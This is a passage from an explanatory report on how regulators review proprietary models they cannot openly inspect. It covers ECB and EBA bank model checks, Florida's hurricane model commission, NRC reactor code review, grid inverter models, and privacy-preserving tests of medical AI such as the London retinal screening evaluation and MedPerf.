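The effect on capital ratios was large. Regulators set capital requirements in proportion to risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved model changes would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio would fall by 0.71 percentage points on average, and by 0.51 at the median bank. For example, a bank with €14 billion of capital and €100 billion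 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14%. If an inspection raises the assets to €105 billion, the ratio falls to 13.3%, even though the bank has lost no money. The ECB could not estimate the full effect in advance because it also depended on how each bank repaired its models.

Inspectors still found many problems in these models, even though supervisors had already approved them and the banks had their own validation teams. This is the best evidence against relying on internal challenge alone. The project also took a long time, with more than four years from preparation to the last reports.

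In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models for banks. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) reports that the ECB expects banks to be able to explain machine learning models adequately and to show that the models' performance justifies their complexity.

### How benchmarking works

Supervisors can also compare models without opening them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank rules across the EU, runs a benchmarking exercise every year. In its simplest form, each bank applies its secret model to the same portfolio and reports only the results:

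1. The EBA specifies the portfolio, the outputs it wants and the date. The EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/2070* (2025) sets out the instruments, instructions and reporting templates for the 2026 exercise.
2. Each bank runs its approved model on its own computers.
3. The bank enters the outputs, such as default probabilities or possible trading losses, in the template.
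4. The EBA and national supervisors calculate the middle of the range and identify results far from it.
5. The supervisor asks the outlying bank to explain.

Supervisors can compare trading models by having all banks value the same hypothetical portfolio. Credit models are harder to compare because, although several banks may lend to the same large company, each has its own mortgage customers. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) therefore also uses banks' actual default rates over the last year and the last five years.

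Suppose ten banks estimate the default risk of the same 500 companies. The figures are invented, but the capital row uses the standard international formula for company loans, assuming a 45% loss on a defaulted loan, an average maturity of 2.5 years and a minimum capital ratio of 8%.

| | Nine banks | Tenth bank |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of default within a year | About 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Defaults expected among 500 companies | 5 | 2 |
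| Capital required for €1 billion of loans | About €74 million | About €50 million |

The tenth bank would need about a third less capital for the same loans, so its supervisor has good reason to ask why. The bank may have built its model on a few prosperous years or failed to count some defaults. But its model could equally be the accurate one, if the other nine added generous safety margins to their estimates.

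The next year's defaults might not settle the matter. Even if the true risk is 1.0%, there is a 12% chance that two or fewer of the 500 companies will default, assuming that defaults are independent. In practice, a recession hurts many companies at once and a boom protects many, so a single year is even weaker evidence than this suggests. The supervisor would have to examine the tenth bank's data and assumptions, and perhaps visit the bank. The ECB used earlier EBA results in this way when it chose models to inspect.

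The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has run similar exercises with hypothetical portfolios. In results published in 2013, large banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky they were, a difference that an AUROC would not show.

Benchmarking lets the bank keep its model and individual consumers' files in-house, which protects the trade secret and the customers. But it depends on the bank's honesty, because a bank that knows which portfolio is the test could adjust its answers. The supervisor can compare those answers with the figures in the bank's regular returns.

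### Agreement can hide a shared error

According to the EBA, the benchmarking exercises help supervisors find unjustified differences between banks. Structured Retail Products' *EBA flags stronger alignment in EU banks risk models in 2025 benchmarking* reports that the results published in June 2026 showed better consistency, with variation remaining in some areas. However, models can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate.

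Suppose the true long-run default risk of those 500 companies is 2%, and nine banks estimate 1.0% because their data all come from the same calm decade. A tenth bank, whose records include a recession, estimates 1.9%. The benchmark would flag the tenth bank as the outlier, even though its estimate is the most accurate. Banks may also adjust their models towards the middle to avoid questions, which would make the agreement look stronger without adding evidence.

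The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a difference from a benchmark does not prove a model wrong, and that a close match can give a bank a "false degree of comfort". Actual defaults from a bad period are a much better test than another bank's model, but supervisors may wait years for them.

### Can supervisors reach the vendor?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for banks' contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor the bank appoints and the supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and let them copy relevant documents on site. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. European supervisors can also directly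 inspect suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system.

A model that predicts loan defaults could well fall under these rules if a vendor runs it for a bank on the vendor's own computers. But the Act mainly covers outages and cyberattacks and sets no accuracy standard for credit models. A vendor might accept a security inspection but still dispute a request for its training data.

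In the US, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine many services that a contractor performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them itself. The regulator does not need the vendor's consent, whereas the private monitor at Upstart had access by agreement. A vendor that keeps its method from a bank might therefore have to show it to an examiner. These examinations have concentrated on firms that run banks' computer systems, and have focused more on security and reliability than on whether a model predicts well. The federal regulator of credit unions has long lacked a comparable power over vendors.

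### Who learns the results?

The public sees very little of this work. The ECB published totals and percentages from its review but did not publish the faults of individual banks' models. In the US, examination findings are confidential supervisory information, which a bank generally may not disclose without the regulator's permission. Supervisors fear that disclosing bad news could set off a run on a bank, and that bankers would be less frank if their answers became public.

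Those are good reasons to keep quiet about a bank that is short of capital, but they are much weaker for a loan-model fault that the bank repaired five years ago. Publishing such cases without customers' data or the model's formula would let researchers study which faults recur and whether supervisors catch them in time. It could also warn other banks that use the same vendor.

A model can pass inspection and still lead a bank to treat borrowers unfairly. A supervisor who checks capital wants to know whether the bank has underestimated its losses. A model that overstates the risk of lending to one group could easily pass that check, because turning away good customers does not endanger the bank. Finding the problem takes a separate fair-lending test.

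## How do insurance and industrial regulators review secret models?

Florida has reviewed private hurricane models since 1996, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed private reactor safety codes since the 1970s. In both cases the regulator's experts see trade secrets that the public cannot. Grid operators have had to plan with models of solar and battery equipment whose inner workings they could not see, and some of those models turned out to be wrong. Most of the models in these examples are physical simulations or conventional statistics, not AI trained on records, so only some of the lessons apply to AI.

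### Why hurricane models are secret

A Florida town can go decades without a major hurricane, so an insurer's past claims are a poor guide to what it should charge there. Insurers instead buy models that simulate thousands of years of storms. For each storm, the model estimates the wind speed at a house, looks up the likely damage for that speed on a curve, and applies the policy's deductible.

In an invented example, a model simulates 50,000 years of hurricanes, which cause $60 million of insured damage to a $400,000 house. That averages $1,200 a year, so the premium has to include at least that much for hurricanes. If the damage curve is 10% too high, the owner pays about $120 a year too much. Vendors such as Verisk and Moody's base these curves partly on insurers' claims records, which a rival cannot easily get.

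Florida law requires home insurance rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge the models used to set those rates. Its 12 members include state officials, actuaries, university experts and the state's insurance consumer advocate.

Florida has unusually strong open-government laws, and vendors of hurricane models refused to explain their trade secrets at public meetings with competitors in the audience. But according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), vendors have been willing to reveal all their trade secrets if the information stays confidential and "within their control". In 2005 the legislature therefore exempted these secrets from the open-records and open-meetings laws. The exemption is now in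 the Florida Statutes (2025), under *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, and covers only secrets used to design and construct a model.

### From public file to vote

The vendor first files a public document explaining how its model meets each of the commission's standards, which cover meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software. The document includes results such as the expected loss in each ZIP code. Vendors may withhold four of the forms as trade secrets. One of them compares the model with claims data from Citizens, the state-backed insurer, so the public may never see one of the most direct tests of accuracy.

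If the commission wants more public information about one vendor's model, it has to add the request to its standards and ask every vendor. The commission reasons that asking only one vendor would force that vendor to tell its competitors more than they disclose in return. The rule makes it harder for a vendor to object that disclosure puts it at a disadvantage. It also slows the process, because the commission normally revises its hurricane standards only every two years.

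Next, a team of outside experts under contract to the state visits the vendor. The team can read the code and data, including any insurance claims the vendor has received since its last review. It also supervises test runs during the visit, so the vendor cannot adjust the model just to produce good results. This gives the team both white-box and outside-the-box access without the vendor having to send its model anywhere.

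Team members take notes in state-supplied workbooks or on the vendor's own materials. The vendor removes any workbook pages containing secrets, and state staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope. Before leaving, team members must confirm that they have deleted all secret material from their computers and emptied the recycle bin. The vendor can also remove secrets from the team's report. If the team disagrees that a passage is secret, that passage also goes into a sealed envelope for the commission to open in private.

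The commission's members then question the vendor in a closed meeting, without phones or laptops of their own. The vendor hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves the room. The state makes a recording, which the public cannot obtain. The visiting experts attend only to confirm that the presentation matches what the vendor showed them on site, and they may not discuss the vendor's secrets with the commissioners.

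The vendor offers to reveal everything, but its presentation at this stage must leave out anything that a contract with a third party forbids it to disclose. An insurer that supplied claims records could impose such a contract.

The commission votes in public, by roll call. A model needs a majority vote on every standard, and a vendor whose model is rejected has 30 days to appeal. Insurers must use accepted models in their rate filings and may not modify them. Six models passed under the 2023 standards. The first votes under the 2025 standards are due between May and July 2027, and acceptance will last until November 2029.

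The vendor has much less influence over the outcome than in New York City's audits of hiring tools. It does not choose the experts, and it cannot limit them to a table it prepared. The main drawback is for the public, who see the vote and an edited report but have to trust the commission's reading of the secret evidence.

### When is a hurricane model "accurate"?

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology judges whether models are "accurate or reliable", terms that the law uses but does not define. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and adds that a model cannot be expected to match known facts exactly because it forecasts random events. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without inherent or known bias.

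This definition of accuracy is circular. If the standards omit something, such as a change in the cost of roof repairs, every accepted model could underestimate losses and still count as accurate. The standards do require vendors to show that their models reproduce known losses from past hurricanes. But a vendor can tune its model to those storms, and checking its forecasts against future ones would take a century.

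Two accepted models can also give different loss estimates for the same house. The commission reviews each model separately, so it does not look for outliers the way European bank supervisors do. However, anyone can compare the public results.

The commission has also been short of expertise. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. It needs seven members present to vote and had only seven, so one absence would have prevented a vote. The visiting team still had 11 experts, but its job is to verify information, not to judge whether a model is appropriate.

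### A public model built from private claims

Florida also paid for its own model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which a team led by Florida International University built for the state's insurance regulator. The commission first accepted it under its 2006 standards and has accepted it under every set of hurricane standards since, up to those of 2023.

Like any newcomer, the model's builders lacked access to insurers' data until the legislature provided it. A separate state law requires home insurers to supply loss data and details of the properties they insured within 30 days of a written request from the regulator or the university centre. The records are open to the model's builders but not to the public, so policyholders' claims stay private.

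A regulator with access to a public hurricane model can run an insurer's portfolio through it and compare the result with the one in the insurer's rate filing. Suppose the private model supports an average hurricane premium of $1,800 and the public one supports $1,300. The regulator still doesn't know which is right, but it has a reason to ask the insurer about the difference and a second set of assumptions to compare with the insurer's. Few regulators of specialist AI have anything similar. A health authority that could require hospitals to contribute records might build a public sepsis model in the same way, but it would need stronger privacy protection because patient records contain far more sensitive information than property insurance claims.

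### The insurance commissioners' plan for vendors

Besides hurricane models, insurers buy outside data and models to price car and home insurance, decide whom to insure, and detect fraud. State regulators supervise the insurers but usually have limited authority over the vendors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, has been drafting a framework to close that gap.

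The table compares NAIC's draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) with its successor, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026). Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the 2025 draft, according to NAIC (2025) minutes.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical treatment, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting of property and casualty insurance, as a first phase |
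| Registration | Required before insurers may use the vendor's data or models | Voluntary |
| Duty to answer regulators | A condition of registration | A condition of registration; also applies when an insurer's filing relies on the vendor |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may disallow the model | The state may bar insurers from using the model or data |

The change began in March 2026, when the working group agreed to start with a registry for pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The law firm Foley noted in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) that the group was considering industry comments that might narrow the registration requirements.

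Registration is voluntary, but a regulator can still demand documentation for an unregistered vendor's model if an insurer relies on it in a rate filing. A vendor that refuses could lose every customer in that state. Regulators therefore have leverage over vendors through the insurers they already supervise, without needing to create a licence for vendors.

The July draft's narrower scope is a bigger loss, because it leaves claims and fraud models to later phases. A model that helps an insurer reject medical claims or flag a customer for fraud can do as much harm as a pricing model.

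Vendors have reason to worry about confidentiality, because a firm that sells in every state could have to send the same secrets to 50 offices with different open-records laws. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that can legally keep it confidential. According to the draft, some states may need new laws to do this.

The registry would also list which insurers have bought each model. A regulator who finds a fault in one insurer's pricing model could then see which other insurers use it, even without inspecting the model itself. Insurers would remain responsible for testing a vendor's model on their own customers.

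### Twelve states test a questionnaire

The NAIC is also writing a common set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that insurance trade groups heavily criticized the plan when regulators discussed it in December 2025. At that point, ten insurers were due to take part in the pilot.

The pilot began in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the questions cover an AI system's purpose, data sources and training data, among other things. NAIC changed the document's name from "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to avoid confusion about its purpose. The supplement does not certify or rate models,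 and it is not a law.

Some states in the pilot added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. States could also change the questions, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). This flexibility helps improve a draft but makes the answers hard to compare. If one state asks for error rates by customer group and another asks only whether the insurer has a testing policy, regulators can't use the answers to tell which insurers' models are fairer.

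NAIC later widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. NAIC's August minutes set out a plan for two rounds of public comment, then adoption at the autumn national meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas. Even if adopted, the supplement would only standardise the questions examiners ask. Examiners would still need the skill to judge the answers and access to outcomes to check them.

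### The nuclear regulator runs its own code

Before a US nuclear plant can operate, its owner must show that the fuel would survive certain accidents, such as a broken pipe that drains the cooling water. Nobody can test this on a working reactor, so the companies that design reactors and fuel use simulation codes, which they keep secret. These codes contain no personal records, so the reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and, for some details, security.

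The vendor sends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a report on its method in two versions, a complete one and a public one with the secrets blanked out. It also has to justify the secrecy in a sworn statement. NRC staff check the equations, compare the code's predictions with laboratory experiments, send written questions, and often inspect supporting files at the vendor's offices. An independent advisory committee may then question both the vendor and the staff, partly in closed session. If the NRC approves the method, it publishes an evaluation, without the secrets, that sets limits on how plants may use the method.

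For important or novel cases, NRC staff also run a confirmatory calculation, in which they simulate the accident with the agency's own code, such as TRACE, which models the flow of water and steam through a reactor. In a loss-of-coolant accident, one of the main limits is that the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C (2,200°F). Suppose the vendor predicts a peak of 1,020°C and the NRC predicts 1,150°C. Both results are under the limit, but the gap suggests that the two codes model something differently, and the staff can ask about the difference.

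The regulator also wants to know how uncertain a prediction is. Some vendors run their code 59 times, each time drawing uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break, at random from their plausible ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So there is a 95% chance that at least 95% of such accidents would stay at or below the highest of the 59 temperatures. If that temperature is below the limit, the vendor has a strong argument. The calculation needs no access to the code's internal workings, but it covers only uncertainty that the vendor included. An error in the code would affect all 59 runs.

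That kind of error has occurred in nuclear fuel codes. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so old fuel runs hotter and holds more heat when an accident begins. Several codes that the NRC approved before 1999 did not account for this properly. Experiments at the Halden research reactor in Norway measured the effect, and the NRC added it to its own fuel code. In 2009 the NRC warned that the older codes could give results that were not cautious enough, and in 2012 it demanded new information from operators of plants that relied on a Westinghouse method.

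The case supports both sides of the argument about expert review. The NRC's specialists had approved codes with a serious gap, which took years to deal with. But they could recognise the gap partly because they had an independent model and public experiments to compare the codes with. Without those, the agency would have depended on the vendors to report the problem.

US rules require a nuclear plant's owner to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about errors in its emergency cooling analysis at least once a year, and within 30 days if they change the predicted peak temperature by more than 50°F (28°C). A similar rule would suit medical and credit models. It could require a vendor to notify every customer when it finds an error that changes a model's sensitivity by more than a set amount. The vendor could do this without revealing how the model works.

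### Sealed models of solar and battery plants

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the grid's alternating current. When lightning or a fire causes a short circuit on a power line, software in the inverter determines within milliseconds whether it keeps running. If too many inverters switch off together, the grid can lose as much power as it would if a large power station failed.

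Grid operators therefore simulate such faults before they let a new plant connect. The most detailed models often contain the manufacturer's actual control software, sealed so that planners can run it but not read it. Planners usually depend on the plant's owner to enter the right settings.

During real faults, many plants did not behave as their models predicted. The table lists four events that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated with regional partners.

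| Event | Solar power lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | About 1,200 MW | Many inverters misread the grid's frequency and switched off; others paused when the voltage fell |
| Canyon 2 fire, California, October 2017 | About 900 MW | Inverters paused at low voltage or switched off after brief voltage spikes |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | About 1,100 MW | Several protective functions, including responses to high voltage |
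| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | About 1,700 MW | Several protective functions, including responses to high current and sudden shifts in the voltage wave |

Conventional power plants also failed in the 2022 event, bringing the total loss close to the largest the Texas grid operator plans for. Some of the solar plants had already failed in 2021. Battery plants in California switched off unexpectedly in two smaller events in March and April 2022.

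Secrecy was only part of the problem. Many planning studies used simplified models that average the voltage over time, which hides spikes lasting a few milliseconds. Some owners had supplied models with default settings that did not match their equipment. But a sealed model makes such mistakes harder to find, because a planner can't look inside it to see that a protective function is missing.

A blackout in South Australia in September 2016 shows how much one unknown setting can matter, though the setting was in wind turbines rather than an AI model. Storms damaged transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. Nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW within seconds because their turbines could ride through only a set number of dips in two minutes, a limit the grid operator's models did not include. The loss overloaded the link to the neighbouring state, and all of South Australia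 lost power. A test with one dip, or even three, might not have revealed the limit, so a tester with only black-box access would have had to guess that the number of dips mattered.

### What grid regulators now require

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, responded with two sets of rules in 2023. One of them, Order No. 2023, required developers of new inverter-based plants to supply two models: a validated model of their equipment, and a generic model chosen from an approved public list and set up to match the plant. If the grid operator studies millisecond effects, the developer must also provide a validated detailed model. Planners can inspect the structure of the generic model even if the manufacturer keeps its own software secret.

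Order No. 901 required NERC to write standards for sharing data, checking models against real behaviour, and keeping plants running through faults. All must be in force by 2030. The first group, which FERC approved in 2025, requires many plants to install recorders, stay connected through specified disturbances, and investigate unexpected losses of output. In May 2025 NERC also issued its highest level of alert, telling owners and grid operators to take a list of essential actions on inverter performance and modelling.

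The recorders may help auditors most. After a fault, engineers can feed the recorded voltage into the sealed model and compare its predicted output with what the plant did. The manufacturer does not have to reveal any code, and the model cannot pass just by meeting a standard on paper. The comparison covers only faults that have happened, so a model could match the recordings for years before a new kind of fault exposed another hidden setting.

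### Which lessons carry over to learned models?

An expert can examine a physical simulation in parts. A Florida reviewer can check that the damage curve never falls as wind speed rises, and an NRC engineer can compare one heat-transfer equation with a laboratory experiment. A neural network that predicts sepsis has no separate part for blood pressure or infection, so a team that spent a week studying its parameters would learn much less. The team would do better to examine the training data and the outcome definition.

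Hospitals and lenders have far more outcomes to check a model against than hurricane and nuclear regulators do. A large hospital sees hundreds of sepsis cases a year, while Florida may wait decades for a storm that tests a model properly. Reviewers of learned models should therefore rely less on expert judgement of the design and more on how well past predictions matched outcomes. For a medical or credit model, they would have little justification for defining accuracy as compliance with a standard.

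Florida's procedures for handling trade secrets could apply almost unchanged to audits of specialist AI models. A visiting team could inspect a vendor's sepsis model on the vendor's computers, supervise runs on test patients, and leave its notes behind. Patient files would need further protection, because an auditor who left their notes behind could still remember a patient they recognised. The rule that new disclosure requirements must apply to every vendor would work for any product with several competitors.

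Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. Florida's approval applies to one version of a model. If a vendor offers that version on two computing platforms, the expected losses must agree to the third decimal place. If a vendor retrained a fraud model every month, each new version would fail such a test, even if the model had improved. A regulator could instead approve how the vendor updates the model, set a minimum accuracy, and test each new version on the same hidden cases.

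The number of models is also a problem. Florida sets aside about four months for visits to a handful of vendors, and the NRC can spend years reviewing one code. At either pace, a regulator could not keep up with even the many locally retrained versions of Epic's sepsis model, though a visiting team could check the design they share.

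## How can a model be tested on records that nobody may share?

Florida's reviewers travel to the vendor to inspect its hurricane model. When an auditor needs patient records, the vendor can instead send its model to wherever the records are held. Someone runs it there, and only the results leave. A hospital can then let outsiders test a model on the records of 200,000 patients without giving anyone a copy.

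An auditor can test a model on confidential records in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved users analyse the records and take out only checked results. This suits a single large collection. If many hospitals hold the records, the auditor can use federated evaluation, which means sending the model to each hospital for testing and collecting only the summary results.

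### The mammography challenge

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition in 2016 and 2017 to detect breast cancer in screening X-rays, was an early large trial of this kind of testing. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, supplied images that the contestants could not download. Teams sent in their software, and the organisers ran it on the images in a closed system. The teams also trained their models there without seeing the images.

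The organisers published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2020. The contest drew 126 teams from 44 countries and used examinations of 85,580 American women. The organisers then repeated the test on 68,008 women in Sweden. The best model had an AUROC of 0.86 in the US and 0.90 in Sweden. However, when the organisers set it to catch as many cancers as the American radiologists had, it cleared only 66% of the women without cancer, while the radiologists had cleared 91%.

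The challenge showed that the method could work on a large scale. But the contestants were volunteers, and most had little to lose from a bad score, unlike a vendor with a product on sale.

### Inside a secure data environment

The best example involving commercial products comes from London. Diabetes can damage the retina, so the English health service regularly photographs the back of the eye in people with diabetes. Up to three trained graders check each set of images and refer patients to hospital if they see signs of serious damage. Several vendors sell AI systems that could replace the first grader.

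Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these systems on a server at Homerton Healthcare, the hospital trust that runs screening in north-east London. They describe the process in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*. The table shows what each party could see.

| Step | Vendor | Hospital | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice run on 1,000 old screening visits | Receives the images, without names or grades | Supplies the images | Check that the software gives the same answers on their server as on the vendor's |
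| Installation | Hands over packaged software that works offline | Hosts the server | Can run the software; sign a confidentiality agreement if the vendor asks |
| Main run on 202,886 visits | Sees neither images nor grades | Keeps the images on its server | See the software's answer for each visit |
| Matching with the human grades | Sees nothing | Supplies grades, age, sex and ethnicity under code numbers | Calculate accuracy for each group |
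| Publication | Sees its own results and its rivals' | Sees the same | Release totals only |

The practice run protects the vendor from a bad result caused by a faulty installation on the researchers' server. Running the software offline protects patients by preventing it from sending their images back to the vendor. The researchers still saw individual records, though without names, because a secure data environment keeps records from leaving but does not hide them from the auditor.

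Getting from invitation to a working, verified installation took between 96 and 460 days, partly because several vendors had built their software for the cloud and struggled to make it run offline. One system would have needed 105 days to process all the images, but the researchers cut this to 15 by running several copies at once. Fajtl and colleagues think a secure cloud environment would have avoided many of these problems.

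An older version of the same idea is to have researchers work in a secure room. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside, work at a secure computer, and cannot take their results home until staff have reviewed them.

### What the London test found

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports results by vendor name. No vendor had trained its system on the images, which came from 126,365 people. Sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 83.7% for Retmarker to 98.7% for NEC. But NEC's system flagged 69.5% of the visits where no referral was needed, compared with 13.5% for MONA's. Human graders would still have to look at about 74% of all visits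 with NEC's system and about 23% with MONA's.

The table gives sensitivity and the false alarm rate by ethnic group. The false alarm rate is the share of visits without referable disease that the system flagged. The table leaves out images that the human graders could not grade.

| System | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, South Asian | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black |
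|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| EyeNuk | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| Evolucare | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

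Artelus and Retmarker were about 7 points less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients, a gap too large to be chance with this many visits. Both also raised fewer false alarms among Black patients, which suggests that they give Black patients lower scores in general, so a different threshold might close much of the gap. Evolucare's system missed more Black patients who needed a referral and also raised slightly more false alarms among those who did not, so no change of threshold can fix both problems.

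Rudnicka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance was equitable across groups. That is fair for the more severe grades of disease, where every system caught at least 95% of cases and results for different ethnic groups usually differed by less than 2 points. The larger gaps come from patients with mild retinal damage and signs of disease in the macula, the centre of the retina. Human graders also disagree most about mild disease, and among patients with good eyesight, each system missed only 5 to 24 who needed an urgent referral. Still, it is generous to call a 7-point gap in detecting these milder cases equitable, because they meet the programme's own standard for referral.

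Age mattered more than ethnicity for some systems. MONA's sensitivity was 90% in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils make older people's images harder to read.

The test was large enough to detect such differences. Fajtl and colleagues chose 200,000 visits so that even the smallest of the three main ethnic groups would include about 300 cases of the most severe disease. Half as many visits would have given only 100 to 150 such cases.

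The human grades are an imperfect standard. Only 10% of the visits that the first grader judged free of disease went to a second grader. If the first grader missed a case that the software found, the test could therefore count the software's answer as a false alarm.

The UK has not yet adopted the software for national screening, and in May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) said the committee did not currently recommend it. A new evidence review had concluded that some systems were as good as the first human grader and could be tried in the health service. The consultation on that review closed in August.

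### Federated evaluation with MedPerf

MedPerf is free software for running the same test at many hospitals. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how it works:

1. A committee, which might include a regulator, doctors and patients' representatives, defines the task, the eligible patients, the correct labels and the measures of accuracy. It also supplies code to prepare the records and score the models. Everyone can see these rules.
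2. Each hospital prepares its own records with that code. With the hospital's consent, the central server receives summary statistics about the dataset, but no patient files.
3. The vendor packages its model and registers it. The committee checks that it runs on sample data.
4. Each hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, which need no internet connection during the test. The hospital sees the predictions, while the vendor and the committee do not.
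5. The scoring code compares the predictions with the labels. The hospital looks at the results and decides whether to send them to the server. The committee then sees the totals, and the vendor sees how its model did.

The auditor in this arrangement sees no individual records, which protects privacy better than the London test but makes errors harder to find. If one hospital reports a sensitivity of 20%, the auditor cannot check the records to see whether the model failed or the hospital mislabelled its patients.

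The hospital's veto in the last step is also a weak point, because a hospital could run the test, dislike the result and send nothing. The committee should publish how many hospitals ran each model and how many reported results.

MedPerf's largest early test was a contest that ran 41 models for outlining brain tumours on scans at 32 hospitals on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models generally performed well on data from new hospitals but failed on some kinds of scan. A test at one or two hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

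Federated evaluation exposes the vendor's model more than the patients' data. A test at 32 hospitals puts 32 copies of the model outside the vendor's control. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledged this risk and left keeping the model secret to later versions of MedPerf. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf became available in August 2026 on protected hardware that hides both the patient data and the model's code.

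Hospitals can also work this way without special software, as the four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model did.

### How to combine the results

Suppose two hospitals test the same sepsis model and each sends only the counts in this table. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | Hospital A: sepsis | Hospital A: no sepsis | Hospital B: sepsis | Hospital B: no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
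| High | 60 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 300 | 20 | 90 |
| Low | 10 | 500 | 20 | 900 |

If only the high group triggers an alert, the model catches 60 of 100 cases at Hospital A and 10 of 50 at Hospital B. Adding the counts gives a combined sensitivity of 70 out of 150, or 47%. Averaging the two rates, 60% and 20%, would wrongly give 40%, because it weights Hospital B's 50 cases as heavily as Hospital A's 100. Auditors should therefore ask hospitals for counts rather than percentages.

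AUROC is harder to combine. In this example it is 0.76 at each hospital, so any average of the two is also 0.76. But for all the patients together it is 0.78, because pooled AUROC also includes comparisons between one hospital's cases and the other's non-cases, which neither hospital can make alone. Many of those pairs are easy to rank correctly, since Hospital A's cases have high scores and Hospital B's non-cases mostly have low ones.

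The table solves this problem because it gives the number of cases and non-cases in each score band for each hospital. The auditor adds up the bands and calculates the AUROC from the totals, as if all the patients were in one file. The hospitals must use the same bands. Patients in the same band count as ties, so three bands give only a rough AUROC, and more bands give a more precise one. For a model that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, one band per score gives exactly the same AUROC as the patient files would.

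The auditor can use the same histograms to calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value at any threshold on the boundary between two bands. To check calibration, the auditor would also need each hospital to send the average predicted risk in each band.

Each hospital's own results can be more useful than the combined figure. A ward uses the model to rank its own patients, so the AUROC that matters there is 0.76. Readers who saw only the combined sensitivity of 47% would not know that the model misses four out of five cases at Hospital B. An auditor should publish each hospital's results, or at least their range, next to the combined figure.

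### How much noise can a small group bear?

Even totals can reveal something about a person. Suppose a hospital reports in one table that the model missed sepsis in 16 of the 40 Black women who had it, and in another that it missed 15 of the 39 who were under 90. The two tables differ by one woman, aged 90 or older. Anyone who can identify her learns that she had sepsis and that the model missed it.

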